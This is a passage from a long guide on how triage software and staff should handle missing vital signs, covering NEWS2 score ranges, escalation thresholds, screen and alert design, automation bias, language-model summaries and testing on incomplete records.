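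The program should check for unobtainable readings before it calculates the score range. The range is the same whether a measurement failed or was skipped, but the Royal College of Physicians wants an immediate response when one failed. If the record gives no reason for a blank, the program should prompt the nurse to record whether anyone tried to take the reading.

### Calculating the score range

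The lower end of the range is the total of the recorded points. The upper end adds the maximum points for each missing item. In NEWS2 the maximum is 3 for each of the six vital signs and 2 for supplemental oxygen, so a patient with nothing recorded has a range of 0 to 20.

The next table covers patients with one vital sign missing and no recorded sign that scores 3.

| Recorded total | Highest possible total | Responses still possible |
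|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 3–4 | Ward-based care, or an urgent review if the missing sign scores 3 |
| 2–3 | 5–6 | Ward-based care or an urgent assessment |
| 4 | 7 | Ward-based care, an urgent assessment or an emergency assessment |
| 5–6 | 8–9 | An urgent or an emergency assessment |
| 7 or more | 10 or more | An emergency assessment, whatever the missing value |

A single missing vital sign therefore leaves the response undecided for every patient who scores below 7. Staff who applied the procedure strictly would have to take a measurement from nearly everyone with a gap, but they wouldn't have to move all those patients up the queue. The range also doesn't show how likely each total is. A patient who scores 0 without a temperature could have a true score of 3, but only if their temperature is 35.0°C or below.

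The ESI has no total score, so a program would list the possible levels instead. An adult who seems to belong at level 3 but has no recorded respiratory rate could be level 2 or level 3. For a child, the program also needs the age, because the limit for respiratory rate depends on it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* gives language models ESI instructions that set the limit at 60 breaths a minute for a baby under one month and 30 for a school-age child, so a rate of 40 is a danger sign only in the school-age child.

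### A NEWS2 case

An alert adult breathing air has an oxygen saturation of 95%, a systolic pressure of 105 mmHg and a pulse of 105. These three readings score 1 point each, for a total of 3. Nobody has counted the respiratory rate or taken the temperature. Each could add between 0 and 3 points, so the full score could be anywhere from 3 to 9.

| | Temperature scores 0 | Temperature scores 1 | Temperature scores 2 | Temperature scores 3 |
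|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate scores 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Respiratory rate scores 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Respiratory rate scores 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Respiratory rate scores 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Only three of the 16 combinations keep the patient in the low band, although those three include the most common readings. The range of possible scores crosses the thresholds at 5 and 7, so the nurse measures the missing vital signs before assigning a category.

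The nurse counts 24 breaths a minute, which scores 2 points and narrows the possible total to between 5 and 8. The patient now needs an urgent assessment whatever the temperature is, so the nurse requests one and takes the temperature in the meantime. It is 38.5°C, which scores 1 point and brings the total to 6. A temperature of 39.1°C or above, or of 35.0°C or below, would have raised the total to at least 7, and the patient would have needed the emergency team.

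A program that filled both gaps with normal values would have reported a score of 3, with the next observations due in four to six hours. With a score of 6, the patient needs hourly observations and, under the College's guidance, needs to see a clinician within 60 minutes.

### Which reading to take first

Each missing sign could add 3 points, so the range alone doesn't show which to measure first. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes a way to choose, using the same-decision probability, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2012. This is the chance that a decision would stay the same after more evidence came in. The lower it is, the stronger the case for collecting more evidence before deciding. The best reading to take next is the one that leaves this probability highest on average.

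Suppose that the two missing signs vary independently and would score as follows among patients with the readings in this case. The percentages are invented.

| Points | Respiratory rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 3% |

The total stays at 4 or below only if the two missing signs add no more than 1 point, which happens in 57% of patients. A decision to treat the patient as low risk would have a 43% chance of being overturned if both signs were measured. Measuring the respiratory rate raises the average same-decision probability to 92%, while measuring the temperature raises it to only 67%. The respiratory rate has the larger effect because it brings the total to 5 or above by itself in 35% of patients, compared with 10% for temperature. If the respiratory rate is normal, the temperature has only a 10% chance of changing the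 band.

A real program would have to estimate these percentages from patients whose vital signs staff measured, and those patients may differ from the ones whose signs staff skipped. In a case like this, a nurse can also avoid the choice by counting breaths while the thermometer takes a reading.

### Provisional categories and deadlines

When a reading has to wait because someone else has the thermometer or a toddler won't stop crying, the patient still needs a place in the queue. Kongensgaard, Fløjstrup and colleagues (2022), in *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, analysed 632,196 visits to five Danish emergency departments. In the four departments that used both complaints and vital signs, 1.6% of patients with no recorded category died within two days, compared with 1.3% of patients in orange, the second most urgent of the five categories. Some of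 the uncategorised patients were probably so ill that they skipped triage, so the missing category may not have caused any deaths. Even so, software should not assume that a patient without a category can wait.

The deadline for taking a missing reading should depend on the most urgent category the patient might turn out to need. *Abnormal vital signs are strong predictors for intensive care unit admission* (Barfod, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2012) describes a Danish hospital that re-evaluates orange patients every 10 minutes, yellow ones every hour and green ones every three hours. If staff provisionally place a patient in green but the patient could belong in orange, they should take the missing reading within 10 minutes. Under NEWS2, a clinician should see a patient with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes, so a patient whose score could be anywhere from 3 to 9 needs the missing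 readings well before then.

The program also needs a rule for a missed deadline. It could alert a named nurse and, if there is still no reading, move the patient up one category. Without such a rule, the provisional category becomes permanent on nights when staff are too busy to revise it.

In the system that Kongensgaard and colleagues studied, a triage nurse could raise a patient's category on suspicion, but only a physician could lower it. That rule suits a category based on full data. If the category is provisional, the nurse should also be able to lower it once the set of readings is complete. Otherwise, every precautionary upgrade would last until a doctor arrived.

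### When to escalate without the reading

Which provisional category to assign depends on how likely serious illness is and how bad each kind of error would be. Let p be the probability that the patient is seriously ill, U the cost of under-triaging someone who is, and O the cost of over-triaging someone who isn't. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O, because it does harm only when the patient is not seriously ill. Leaving the patient where they are has an expected cost of p × U. Escalating is the better choice when

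p × U > (1 − p) × O

which rearranges to

p > O ÷ (O + U)

If over-triage has a weight of 1 and under-triage a weight of 19, the threshold for escalation is 1 ÷ 20, or a 5% risk of serious illness. At exactly 5%, one patient in a group of 20 is seriously ill. Escalating all 20 causes 19 unnecessary escalations, which together carry the same weight as missing the one sick patient.

| Cost of under-triage, if over-triage costs 1 | Escalate when the risk is above |
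|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

The weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement, and 19 is only an illustration. In *Improving the prioritization of children at the emergency department*, Zachariasse, Maconochie and colleagues (2021) tested new vital-sign rules for the Manchester system. They agreed among themselves to accept no more than nine over-triaged children for each truly urgent child found, which implies a threshold of 10%. But their cut-offs for the high-urgency rules allowed up to 15 extra false alarms for each extra urgent child, which implies about 6%. They acknowledge that some departments could tolerate fewer than nine.

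The harm from over-triage also varies with crowding. An unnecessary escalation does little harm in an empty department, but in a full one it may delay care for someone who is dying. If crowding doubles that harm from 1 to 2 and the harm from under-triage stays at 19, the threshold rises to 9.5%. But crowding also makes under-triage worse because the patient waits longer, so a busy night doesn't automatically justify a higher threshold.

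The formula works only if p accounts for the missing vital sign. In the earlier one-input example, the true average risk was 2.9%, but filling in a normal respiratory rate gave 0.7%. If failing to escalate a patient who needs it is 49 times as bad as escalating one who doesn't, the threshold is 2%. Staff should therefore escalate the patient, but a program using the 0.7% estimate would leave the patient waiting.

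Measuring the missing vital sign is a third option, and the same arithmetic shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose a patient has a 4% risk of serious illness, and the harm is 1 for an unnecessary escalation and 19 for a missed illness. The expected harm is 0.76 (0.04 × 19) if the patient stays in the current category and 0.96 if the patient is escalated. If a respiratory rate would identify 60% of seriously ill patients and give a false alarm in 10% of the others, acting on it lowers the expected harm to about 0.40. Measuring is therefore the best choice as long as the effort counts for less than about a third of an unnecessary escalation, as a minute spent counting breaths almost certainly does.

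### How language models weigh the two errors

A language model also makes this trade-off, usually without anyone having specified how bad each kind of error is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured it in two models each from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 variants. They reused Ramaswamy and colleagues' 1,248 test cases for ChatGPT Health.

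For each case, the researchers asked the model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They then found the probability at which the model switched to recommending emergency care and used the formula above to convert it into a ratio of the harm of a missed emergency to the harm of an unnecessary visit. A model that switches at about 9%, or one in 11, acts as though a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

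When the variants had no instructions on how to weigh different errors, their implied ratios varied widely, from a moderate to a strong preference for safety. The ratio also changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that switches to another model, or just to a cheaper setting, may therefore unintentionally change its triage policy.

ChatGPT Health was much less cautious. It caught about 48% of the clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families in the main comparison caught 94–100%, with false alarms in 12–28%. All the models in that comparison ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how heavily each model implicitly weighs missed emergencies against false alarms. The evidence is narrow, because the 64 clear emergencies were all versions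 of two illnesses. When Yamin and colleagues also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

The researchers then added a plain-language statement to the prompt of how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught about 50% more emergencies when told that missing one was five or ten times as serious, with no increase in false alarms. Lowering the referral threshold alone would normally increase false alarms, so the model's default decisions were probably inconsistent, in addition to its threshold being too high.

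Not every variant followed the instruction closely:

| Variants | Response to the stated costs |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on | Followed them closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed them closely |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but less far than instructed, especially at the extremes |

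A hospital can instead ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold in ordinary software. The obvious threshold of 5% may be wrong, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Among patients given a 5% risk, for example, the share who needed emergency care was not 5%. Yamin and colleagues suggest having clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choosing the threshold whose errors would do the least total harm in that sample. This works if the model ranks patients well by risk and its errors stay stable over time.

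Their main results pool cases with and without measurements, so they don't show whether a threshold suited to complete records also suits incomplete ones. Until someone tests this, a hospital should include plenty of incomplete records in the sample and check the errors on those records separately.

### How often vital signs change a triage decision

How much missing vital signs matter depends on how often the readings would change a patient's category. Cooper, Schriger and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of vital signs on triage decisions*, asked 625 experienced nurses at 24 emergency departments to choose an urgency for each patient before and after taking vital signs. The readings changed the choice for 7.9% of the 14,285 patients, raising the urgency for 5.5% and lowering it for 2.4%.

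Changes were more common among children aged two or under (11.4%) and people aged 75 or over (9.9%) than among everyone else (7.5%). They were also more common when the nurse had trouble communicating with the patient (11.2%, compared with 7.7%). Nurses can judge these patients least well from conversation, so a missing reading deserves more attention. The choices were hypothetical and ranged from calling an ambulance to home care. Only one choice specified an emergency department visit within two hours, so the study may have missed changes in the order of patients within a department.

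Barfod and colleagues found a similar figure among 6,279 adults admitted to a Danish hospital. The hospital's triage system gives each patient one colour for the complaint and one for the vital signs, and the more urgent colour sets the category. The vital signs alone set the category in 6% of patients, the complaint alone set it in 52.3%, and the two colours matched in the rest.

That 6% includes many of the sickest patients. In Barfod and colleagues' data, 96 patients had vital signs in red, the most urgent colour, and also had a colour assigned for their complaint. Without vital signs, 58 of them would have dropped at least one category, because their complaint had a less urgent colour.

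Barfod and colleagues also found that the odds of dying in hospital were about four times as high for patients with one abnormal vital sign, and 12 times as high for patients with two, as for patients with none. A missing respiratory rate is therefore more worrying when oxygen saturation is low than when it is normal.

In children, Zachariasse and colleagues found a smaller effect, partly because they used vital signs more selectively. They developed rules for heart rate and respiratory rate on 87,081 visits to five European emergency departments and tested them on another 30,357. In the test visits, the rules changed the category of 744 children (2.5%). Under-triage fell by 200 children and over-triage rose by 536, so about 2.7 more children were over-triaged for each one no longer under-triaged.

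Much of that effect depended on missing readings. About 42% of the children had no recorded heart rate and 52% no recorded respiratory rate, and the researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation. When they used only recorded readings, the rules changed the category of 301 children instead of 744. If the imputed values were about right, using only recorded readings missed more than half of the changes that complete measurement would have produced.

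Under-triage can also be more common when readings are missing. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study from Brazil, found that high-acuity patients without an oxygen saturation had 2.81 times the odds of under-triage to a moderate ESI level (95% interval 1.23 to 5.74). The odds ratio for patients with a dangerously low saturation was slightly lower, at 2.18. The interval for missing readings is wide, and the association doesn't show that the gap caused the error.

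### Would acting on every gap swamp the department?

One objection to acting on gaps is that they are too common. If staff escalated everyone with a missing reading, the urgent category would fill with people who could have waited, and the sickest patients would wait behind them.

*Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* (Seiger, van Veen and colleagues, 2014) used records of 60,735 children to test a rule that put any child with an abnormal heart rate in the "very urgent" category, whatever the complaint. The rule moved up 7,298 children, or 12%. Only 11% of those children needed admission, the same proportion as among all the children in the study, and the rule made the triage system worse at predicting admission. A similar rule for respiratory rate moved up 10% and didn't help either.

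Those children had abnormal readings or, by the researchers' estimates, were likely to have them. Escalating children just because a reading was missing would have been worse. Heart rate was missing for 29,028 of the children, nearly half, and moving all of them to "very urgent" would have left the department doing little to sort patients by urgency.

The objection is right about escalation but is much weaker against measurement. A department that sees 200 patients a day and misses the respiratory rate in a fifth of them, about the proportion in the Dutch registry, would need to count it for 40 patients. That would take about 40 minutes of nursing time a day, plus the time to reach the patients. If the department's records were as complete as those in *ELICITED*, about ten patients at most would need a count.

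Full sets of vital signs take longer. The University of Southampton's EvidenceBrief (2021) summarises a study in which observers timed 715 sets on 16 wards in four English hospitals. A set took 5 minutes 1 second on average, including preparation, and 6 minutes 26 seconds with all interruptions. If none of the 40 patients had any readings, taking a full set for each would require more than three hours a day. The brief also cites evidence that registered nurses already miss or delay about 35% of sets, so a rule that adds measurements without adding staff may just cause other patients' readings to be missed.

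Nurses could save some of that time by measuring patients in rounds. On the wards, doing this for five patients at a time took 12% less time per patient than measuring them individually, mainly because the nurse fetched the equipment once. A triage department could do the same for people in the waiting room, as long as patients with the earliest deadlines didn't have to wait for the round. Electronic recording saved no time compared with paper.

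Staff can also prioritize patients whose complaints make a missing vital sign most dangerous. Zachariasse and colleagues used the same two vital signs as Seiger and colleagues but tied each rule to particular complaints. Respiratory rate improved triage for children who had breathing problems or were generally unwell, and heart rate improved it for those with skin, neurological or psychiatric complaints. Neither helped with trauma or musculoskeletal complaints.

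The Danish comparison also supports giving weight to the complaint. Kongensgaard and colleagues found that departments using complaints and vital signs put 79% of patients who soon needed intensive care in one of the two most urgent categories, compared with 44% at a department using vital signs, plus a pain score for surgical patients. The departments that used complaints also had more over-triage, and because the two systems ran in different hospitals, other differences may explain part of the results. A complete set of normal readings should therefore not lower a category that the complaint justifies. Filling in missing vital signs removes one source of false reassurance, but many critically ill patients have normal readings.

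### An ankle injury and a breathless patient

Teresa, Subhi and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Emergency Care Data Set (ECDS) Presentation Codes*, recorded outcomes by complaint for 84,999 patients who came to a Cambridge emergency department in 2021.

| Complaint | Patients | Died within a day | Died within 30 days | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury of hip, leg, knee, ankle or foot | 7,427 | 0 | 0.2% | 8.8% |
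| Chest pain | 5,953 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| Short of breath | 3,735 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 65.5% |
| Generalised weakness | 1,831 | 0.4% | 6.5% | 59.3% |
| Unknown | 270 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 27.0% |

A 24-year-old walks in with a twisted ankle and a 70-year-old arrives short of breath, and neither has a recorded respiratory rate. If "serious illness" means death within 30 days and the threshold is a 5% risk, the average breathless patient is already above it and the average patient with a leg injury is far below it. Staff should count the 70-year-old's breaths immediately or, if nobody can, assign a more urgent provisional category. The 24-year-old can stay in a low category without a count.

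The choice of outcome matters as much as the weight given to each kind of error. Neither group reaches 5% if the outcome is death within a day, but both do if it is admission, and the program would then escalate the twisted ankle. A hospital therefore has to define serious illness before it chooses a threshold. The table also reflects the treatment these patients received, and chest pain looks fairly safe partly because doctors investigate it promptly.

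Injuries to the arms and legs made up 18.6% of the Cambridge patients, so a program that did not raise the category for missing vital signs in otherwise well people with such injuries would avoid a large share of the unnecessary upgrades. A program that assigned risk by how alarming a complaint sounds would make mistakes, because patients with generalised weakness died about ten times as often as those with chest pain. Patients with an unknown complaint were also at higher risk than average, although only nine of them died. If a record lacks both the complaint and the vital signs, there are no grounds for a low category.

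An 80-year-old may have hurt her ankle because she fainted, and the record may mention only the ankle. The nurse should ask why she fell before a program lets staff measure a missing pulse or blood pressure later.

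## Showing an incomplete result to staff

A triage program can handle a missing vital sign correctly and still mislead staff if its screen shows only a score. MNSI, which investigates maternity and newborn safety incidents in England, has looked into several events in which an electronic record calculated an early warning score from an incomplete set of observations. According to MNSI's *Safety spotlight* (2024), staff could not always tell that the set was incomplete, and in some cases they escalated care late. MNSI advises hospitals to check whether their system produces a score from incomplete observations, such as a pulse and a blood pressure alone, and whether it warns the user.

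### What the message should contain

Staff need to know the category, which values are missing and why, the range of possible scores, what to measure next, who will do it and by when. Take the alert adult with a recorded NEWS2 total of 4 whose breaths nobody has counted. It is 14:30, and the hospital's rules put the patient in a provisional "urgent" category. A poor message would be:

> NEWS2: 4. Low risk. Vital signs stable. Next observations due at 18:30.

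A better one would be:

> This patient is provisionally urgent. The NEWS2 score is incomplete and could be from 4 to 7 because the respiratory rate is missing. No one has tried to measure it. Priya Shah, triage nurse, should count the patient's breaths for one minute by 14:35. If the rate is 25 or more, or 8 or less, staff should call the emergency team. If there is no rate by 14:35, the nurse in charge takes over.

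Every part of the poor message treats the missing respiratory rate as normal. The better message shows the range where staff expect the score, so nobody can read out the 4 without the rest of the range. It names a nurse because people easily leave a task for "nursing staff" to someone else. It gives a clock time because someone who reads "within five minutes" late would think the deadline is later than it is. A respiratory rate from 12 to 20 would confirm the total of 4, and the nurse could then lower the category.

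The wording has to change with the reason for the gap:

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| A working oximeter gives no reading | Oxygen saturation: no reading from either hand or ear at 14:32. Call a clinician now. |
| The recorded readings already score 7 | NEWS2 at least 7. Emergency assessment now. Take the temperature during treatment. |
| The patient refuses the cuff | Blood pressure: refused at 14:25. Talk to the patient and offer again by 14:35. |
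| The record gives no reason | Respiratory rate: blank. Did anyone try to measure it? |

### Three designs for the same patient

| Design | What staff see | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the score | "No score: respiratory rate missing" | No falsely low number | Staff may take no score to mean no problem |
| Partial score with a flag | "NEWS2 4 (incomplete)" | The recorded points can still trigger a response | Staff may remember the 4 and forget the flag |
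| Provisional category with a task | "Urgent (provisional). Count breaths by 14:35." | The patient has a place in the queue and a nurse has the job of completing the set | More prompts and more work |

The evidence for choosing between them is indirect, but it favours the provisional category.

### The "Missing Data" placeholder

*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that shows staff the words "Missing Data" instead of a score when a value is missing. The model estimates the chance that a patient will go 96 hours without dying, entering intensive care, needing a lot of oxygen or returning to hospital after discharge. Four New York hospitals wanted it to help find patients well enough to leave, because beds were short. The program recalculates the score every 30 minutes and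 colours it green, orange or red. When the researchers tested the model on past records, they filled the gaps, mostly by carrying earlier values forward, but in the live record a missing value stops the calculation.

Showing "Missing Data" instead of a score is a cautious choice for a model whose main use is to support discharge. A patient without a score gets no green label, and the likely result is a longer stay. At triage, staff use the score to call for help, so the same placeholder could remove a warning. A patient with a systolic pressure of 85 and no recorded temperature would have no score, although the blood pressure alone is worth 3 points on NEWS2, enough to require an urgent review. The placeholder also doesn't show a nurse which value to measure.

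The rest of the New York display is worth copying. The patient list has a column for the coloured score, and a box that opens under the cursor shows a trend line and the value of every input, so a doctor who spots an implausible respiratory rate can discount the result. However, the box shows "N/A" for the oxygen flow through nasal tubes when a patient is on a stronger device, so at a glance the patients who need the most oxygen can look as if they have a missing value.

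### When the program defers

Staff may behave differently when they know a program has withheld its result than when they have no program. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones with "the model defers to you".

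The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers marked for withholding, about nine in ten of them wrong.

| Result | No AI (%) | Wrong AI predictions visible (%) | AI defers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Needed treatments missed | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 | 55 | 41 |

Deferring eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not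 test that difference statistically.

The AI in this experiment deferred because its predictions were wrong, and the clinicians could see the full case. A triage nurse whose program withholds a score has less information, because the reading is missing too. The cases without AI also always came first in the experiment, so tiredness may explain part of the change. If a hospital withholds scores, the screen should show an instruction in the empty space, such as "No score yet. Count breaths now."

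### How a partial score loses its flag

A triage program that waits for a full set of vital signs would hide any alarming readings in an incomplete set. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients at a British hospital. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained readings that should have triggered an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete sets, and staff were less likely to score the alerts in incomplete sets correctly.

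A partial score keeps these alerts, but staff have to notice the flag. *Visualization of missing data* (2024) reviews experiments on how people read graphs with gaps. In one, people could fail to notice that data were missing when designers had filled in a default value, and they preferred a gap with a symbol explaining the reason. In another, an empty space with an explanation gave people the most confidence in their decisions. Greater confidence doesn't mean the decisions are more accurate, though. In a third experiment, drawing a straight line across the gap also raised confidence, and such a line could make a patient's record look better than it is.

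Some evidence suggests that showing people where data is missing improves how they make decisions. In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021), one group used a scatterplot that hid incomplete items, and another used one that showed estimates for them. The second group used the estimates to consider the quality of the data and made more consistent decisions. However, reading a scatterplot is very different from glancing at a score in a crowded department.

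Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed staff at French trauma centres about models that predict severe bleeding. Nearly all of the 23 who answered one question said that an average haemoglobin value, offered in place of the patient's own, would not affect their decision. One asked for any filled-in value to be clearly marked, ideally with its uncertainty. Only 55 of the 214 people invited responded, and their answers may not match what they do on a shift.

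The running total in SEND, the Oxford tablet system that Wong and colleagues designed, is a partial score until the nurse enters the last value. It helps the nurse see which sign is abnormal, but if someone interrupts the nurse after three readings, a low number may stay on the screen. A simple fix would be to label the total "so far" until the set is complete.

### A reassuring score and two failed readings

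*Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients*, a report by England's former Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes how a score can be passed on without its context. In 2017 a 58-year-old woman came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain, 13 days after emergency surgery. Her early warning score reached 7, then fell to 3 while she was receiving intravenous fluid. Staff took this as improvement and sent her to a surgical ward with a porter but no clinical escort. The handover form had space only for the latest score, and the ward nurses did not know that it had been going up and down.

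On the ward, a healthcare assistant tried an oximeter on the patient's hands and big toes and a cuff on both arms, but couldn't get an oxygen saturation or a blood pressure. A second machine gave no readings either. The assistant told a nurse, but nobody escalated immediately. The patient was awake and talking, and the ward's junior doctor was in the operating theatre. About two hours and 20 minutes after she arrived, staff called the critical care team, who found her breathing 32 times a minute with a recorded temperature of 28°C. She died early the next morning of shock caused by a blocked bowel.

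HSIB found many causes, including scattered paper records, heavy workloads and confusion about which team was responsible for her, so a better screen might not have saved her. But two machines had failed to get two vital signs, and nothing in the ward's routine prompted an emergency call when that happened. The Royal College of Physicians added its rule on unobtainable readings to the NEWS2 guidance about three years later.

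### Over-reliance on automated advice

A falsely low score can cause two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A nurse may follow the wrong advice and leave the patient waiting (commission), or may never count the patient's breaths because the program did not prompt for it (omission).

Experience only partly protects staff from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI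 was fictional and its error rate was high, so these figures don't predict what happens in a real department. But a triage program would build trust in much the same way, because most patients with low scores are at low risk.

Explaining a score doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than without AI. Listing four normal readings under "low risk" may therefore make the score more convincing without drawing attention to the fifth, which nobody took.

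Evidence from real consultations is more encouraging. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes written by those who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's text. But the comparison did not separate out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a false "normal".

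### Prompts, interruptions and colour

Staff respond less when they get too many alerts, which is a drawback of prompting them about every gap. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Only five of the studies looked at what happened to the patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can be the right decision, for instance when the alert is a duplicate.

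Alerts about vital signs have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerting. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and four found mixed effects. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

The number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than how long staff have been receiving them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.27 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one, which would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop. Responses to six new reminders did not decline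 over time. The study compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. The results still support putting all of a patient's missing readings in one message rather than sending a prompt for each.

In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, providers responded far more to alerts that interrupted them than to passive ones, and the researchers suggest a limit of two or three alerts per visit. A limit is harmless for advice about smoking, but if a respiratory rate is still missing when the limit is reached, the program should pass the task to someone else.

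Timing matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose. A better moment is when the nurse saves an incomplete set, with the patient and the equipment still there. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends making the interruption proportional to how critical the matter is, which could work like this:

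| Situation | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The missing value cannot change the response | A note in the record |
| The missing value could change the response | One prompt on saving, then a task in the named nurse's list |
| The deadline has passed | An interrupting alert to the named nurse and the nurse in charge |
| An attempt with working equipment gave no reading | An immediate interrupting alert to a clinician |

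The colour of an incomplete result should match its category, and the word "provisional" should appear beside it because some staff cannot distinguish red from green. The result should be green only if every score in its range belongs in the green category. Grey is a poor alternative because it can look like a switched-off field. Even with complete data, a green result doesn't guarantee that a patient is safe. In the New York hospitals' live test, about one green prediction in 15 preceded an adverse event within 96 hours.

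Other colours on the screen also draw staff's attention. In the department HSIB investigated, the tracking system listed patients by waiting time and coloured those approaching the four-hour limit, so the brightest entry could be a patient with a sore throat who had waited a long time.

### Generated summaries

A generated summary can falsely reassure staff even when the screen is carefully designed to avoid this. "Vital signs normal" is untrue if nobody counted the patient's breaths, even when every recorded reading is normal. Someone who reads only the summary can't see that a reading is missing, and may copy the phrase into the next note, where it looks like a clinician's finding. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than the result justifies, although the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

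Some phrases make the same claim less obviously:

| What the record contains | Misleading summary | Accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| No temperature | "Afebrile" (without fever) | "Temperature not taken" |
| One blood pressure | "Blood pressure stable" | "Blood pressure 124/78 at 14:20, single reading" |
| A comment that the patient looks comfortable, no respiratory rate | "Breathing normally" | "Looks comfortable; breaths not counted" |
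| Two failed oximeter attempts | "Oxygen saturation unavailable" | "No oxygen reading from either hand at 14:32; clinician called" |

Telling the model to avoid such phrases may not be enough. It is safer for ordinary software to write the sentence about vital signs from the recorded fields, noting any that are blank, and for the language model to write only the rest. The software can then search the model's text for words such as "stable", "afebrile" and "unremarkable", and hold back the summary if no reading supports them. A word list will miss some phrasings, so the nurse who signs the summary should have the readings on the same screen.

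## Testing, regulating and monitoring the system

Developers often test triage programs only on complete records, so the results are a poor guide to how a program will perform when a patient's respiratory rate is missing. A hospital should test a program on incomplete records before staff rely on it, and keep checking it afterwards, because the pattern of missing vital signs changes with staff habits. The protocol below is a suggestion based on published methods, and no professional body has endorsed it.

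### Why complete records overstate safety

Suppose a program gives high urgency to 95% of seriously ill patients with complete vital signs, but to only 70% of those with a missing reading. If 30% of seriously ill patients have a missing reading, the program catches 87.5% of them overall and misses one in eight. In a test that used only complete records, it would miss one in 20. These figures are invented, but any program that does worse on incomplete records will look safer than it is if it is tested only on complete ones.

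Leaving out incomplete records also removes patients whom staff rushed past the triage desk. Tests that delete readings, such as Aljohani and colleagues', usually have the same weakness.

A hospital needs two kinds of test. In the first, testers delete readings from complete records and compare the program's new answers with its original ones, which isolates the effect of a missing reading. In the second, they run the program on records that already had gaps, where readings were missing for real reasons, and compare its answers with what happened to the patients.

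### Removing readings

Testers should first choose the program's version, its settings and, for a language model, the prompt, and keep them the same throughout the test. A language model can give different answers for the same record, so testers should run each record several times.

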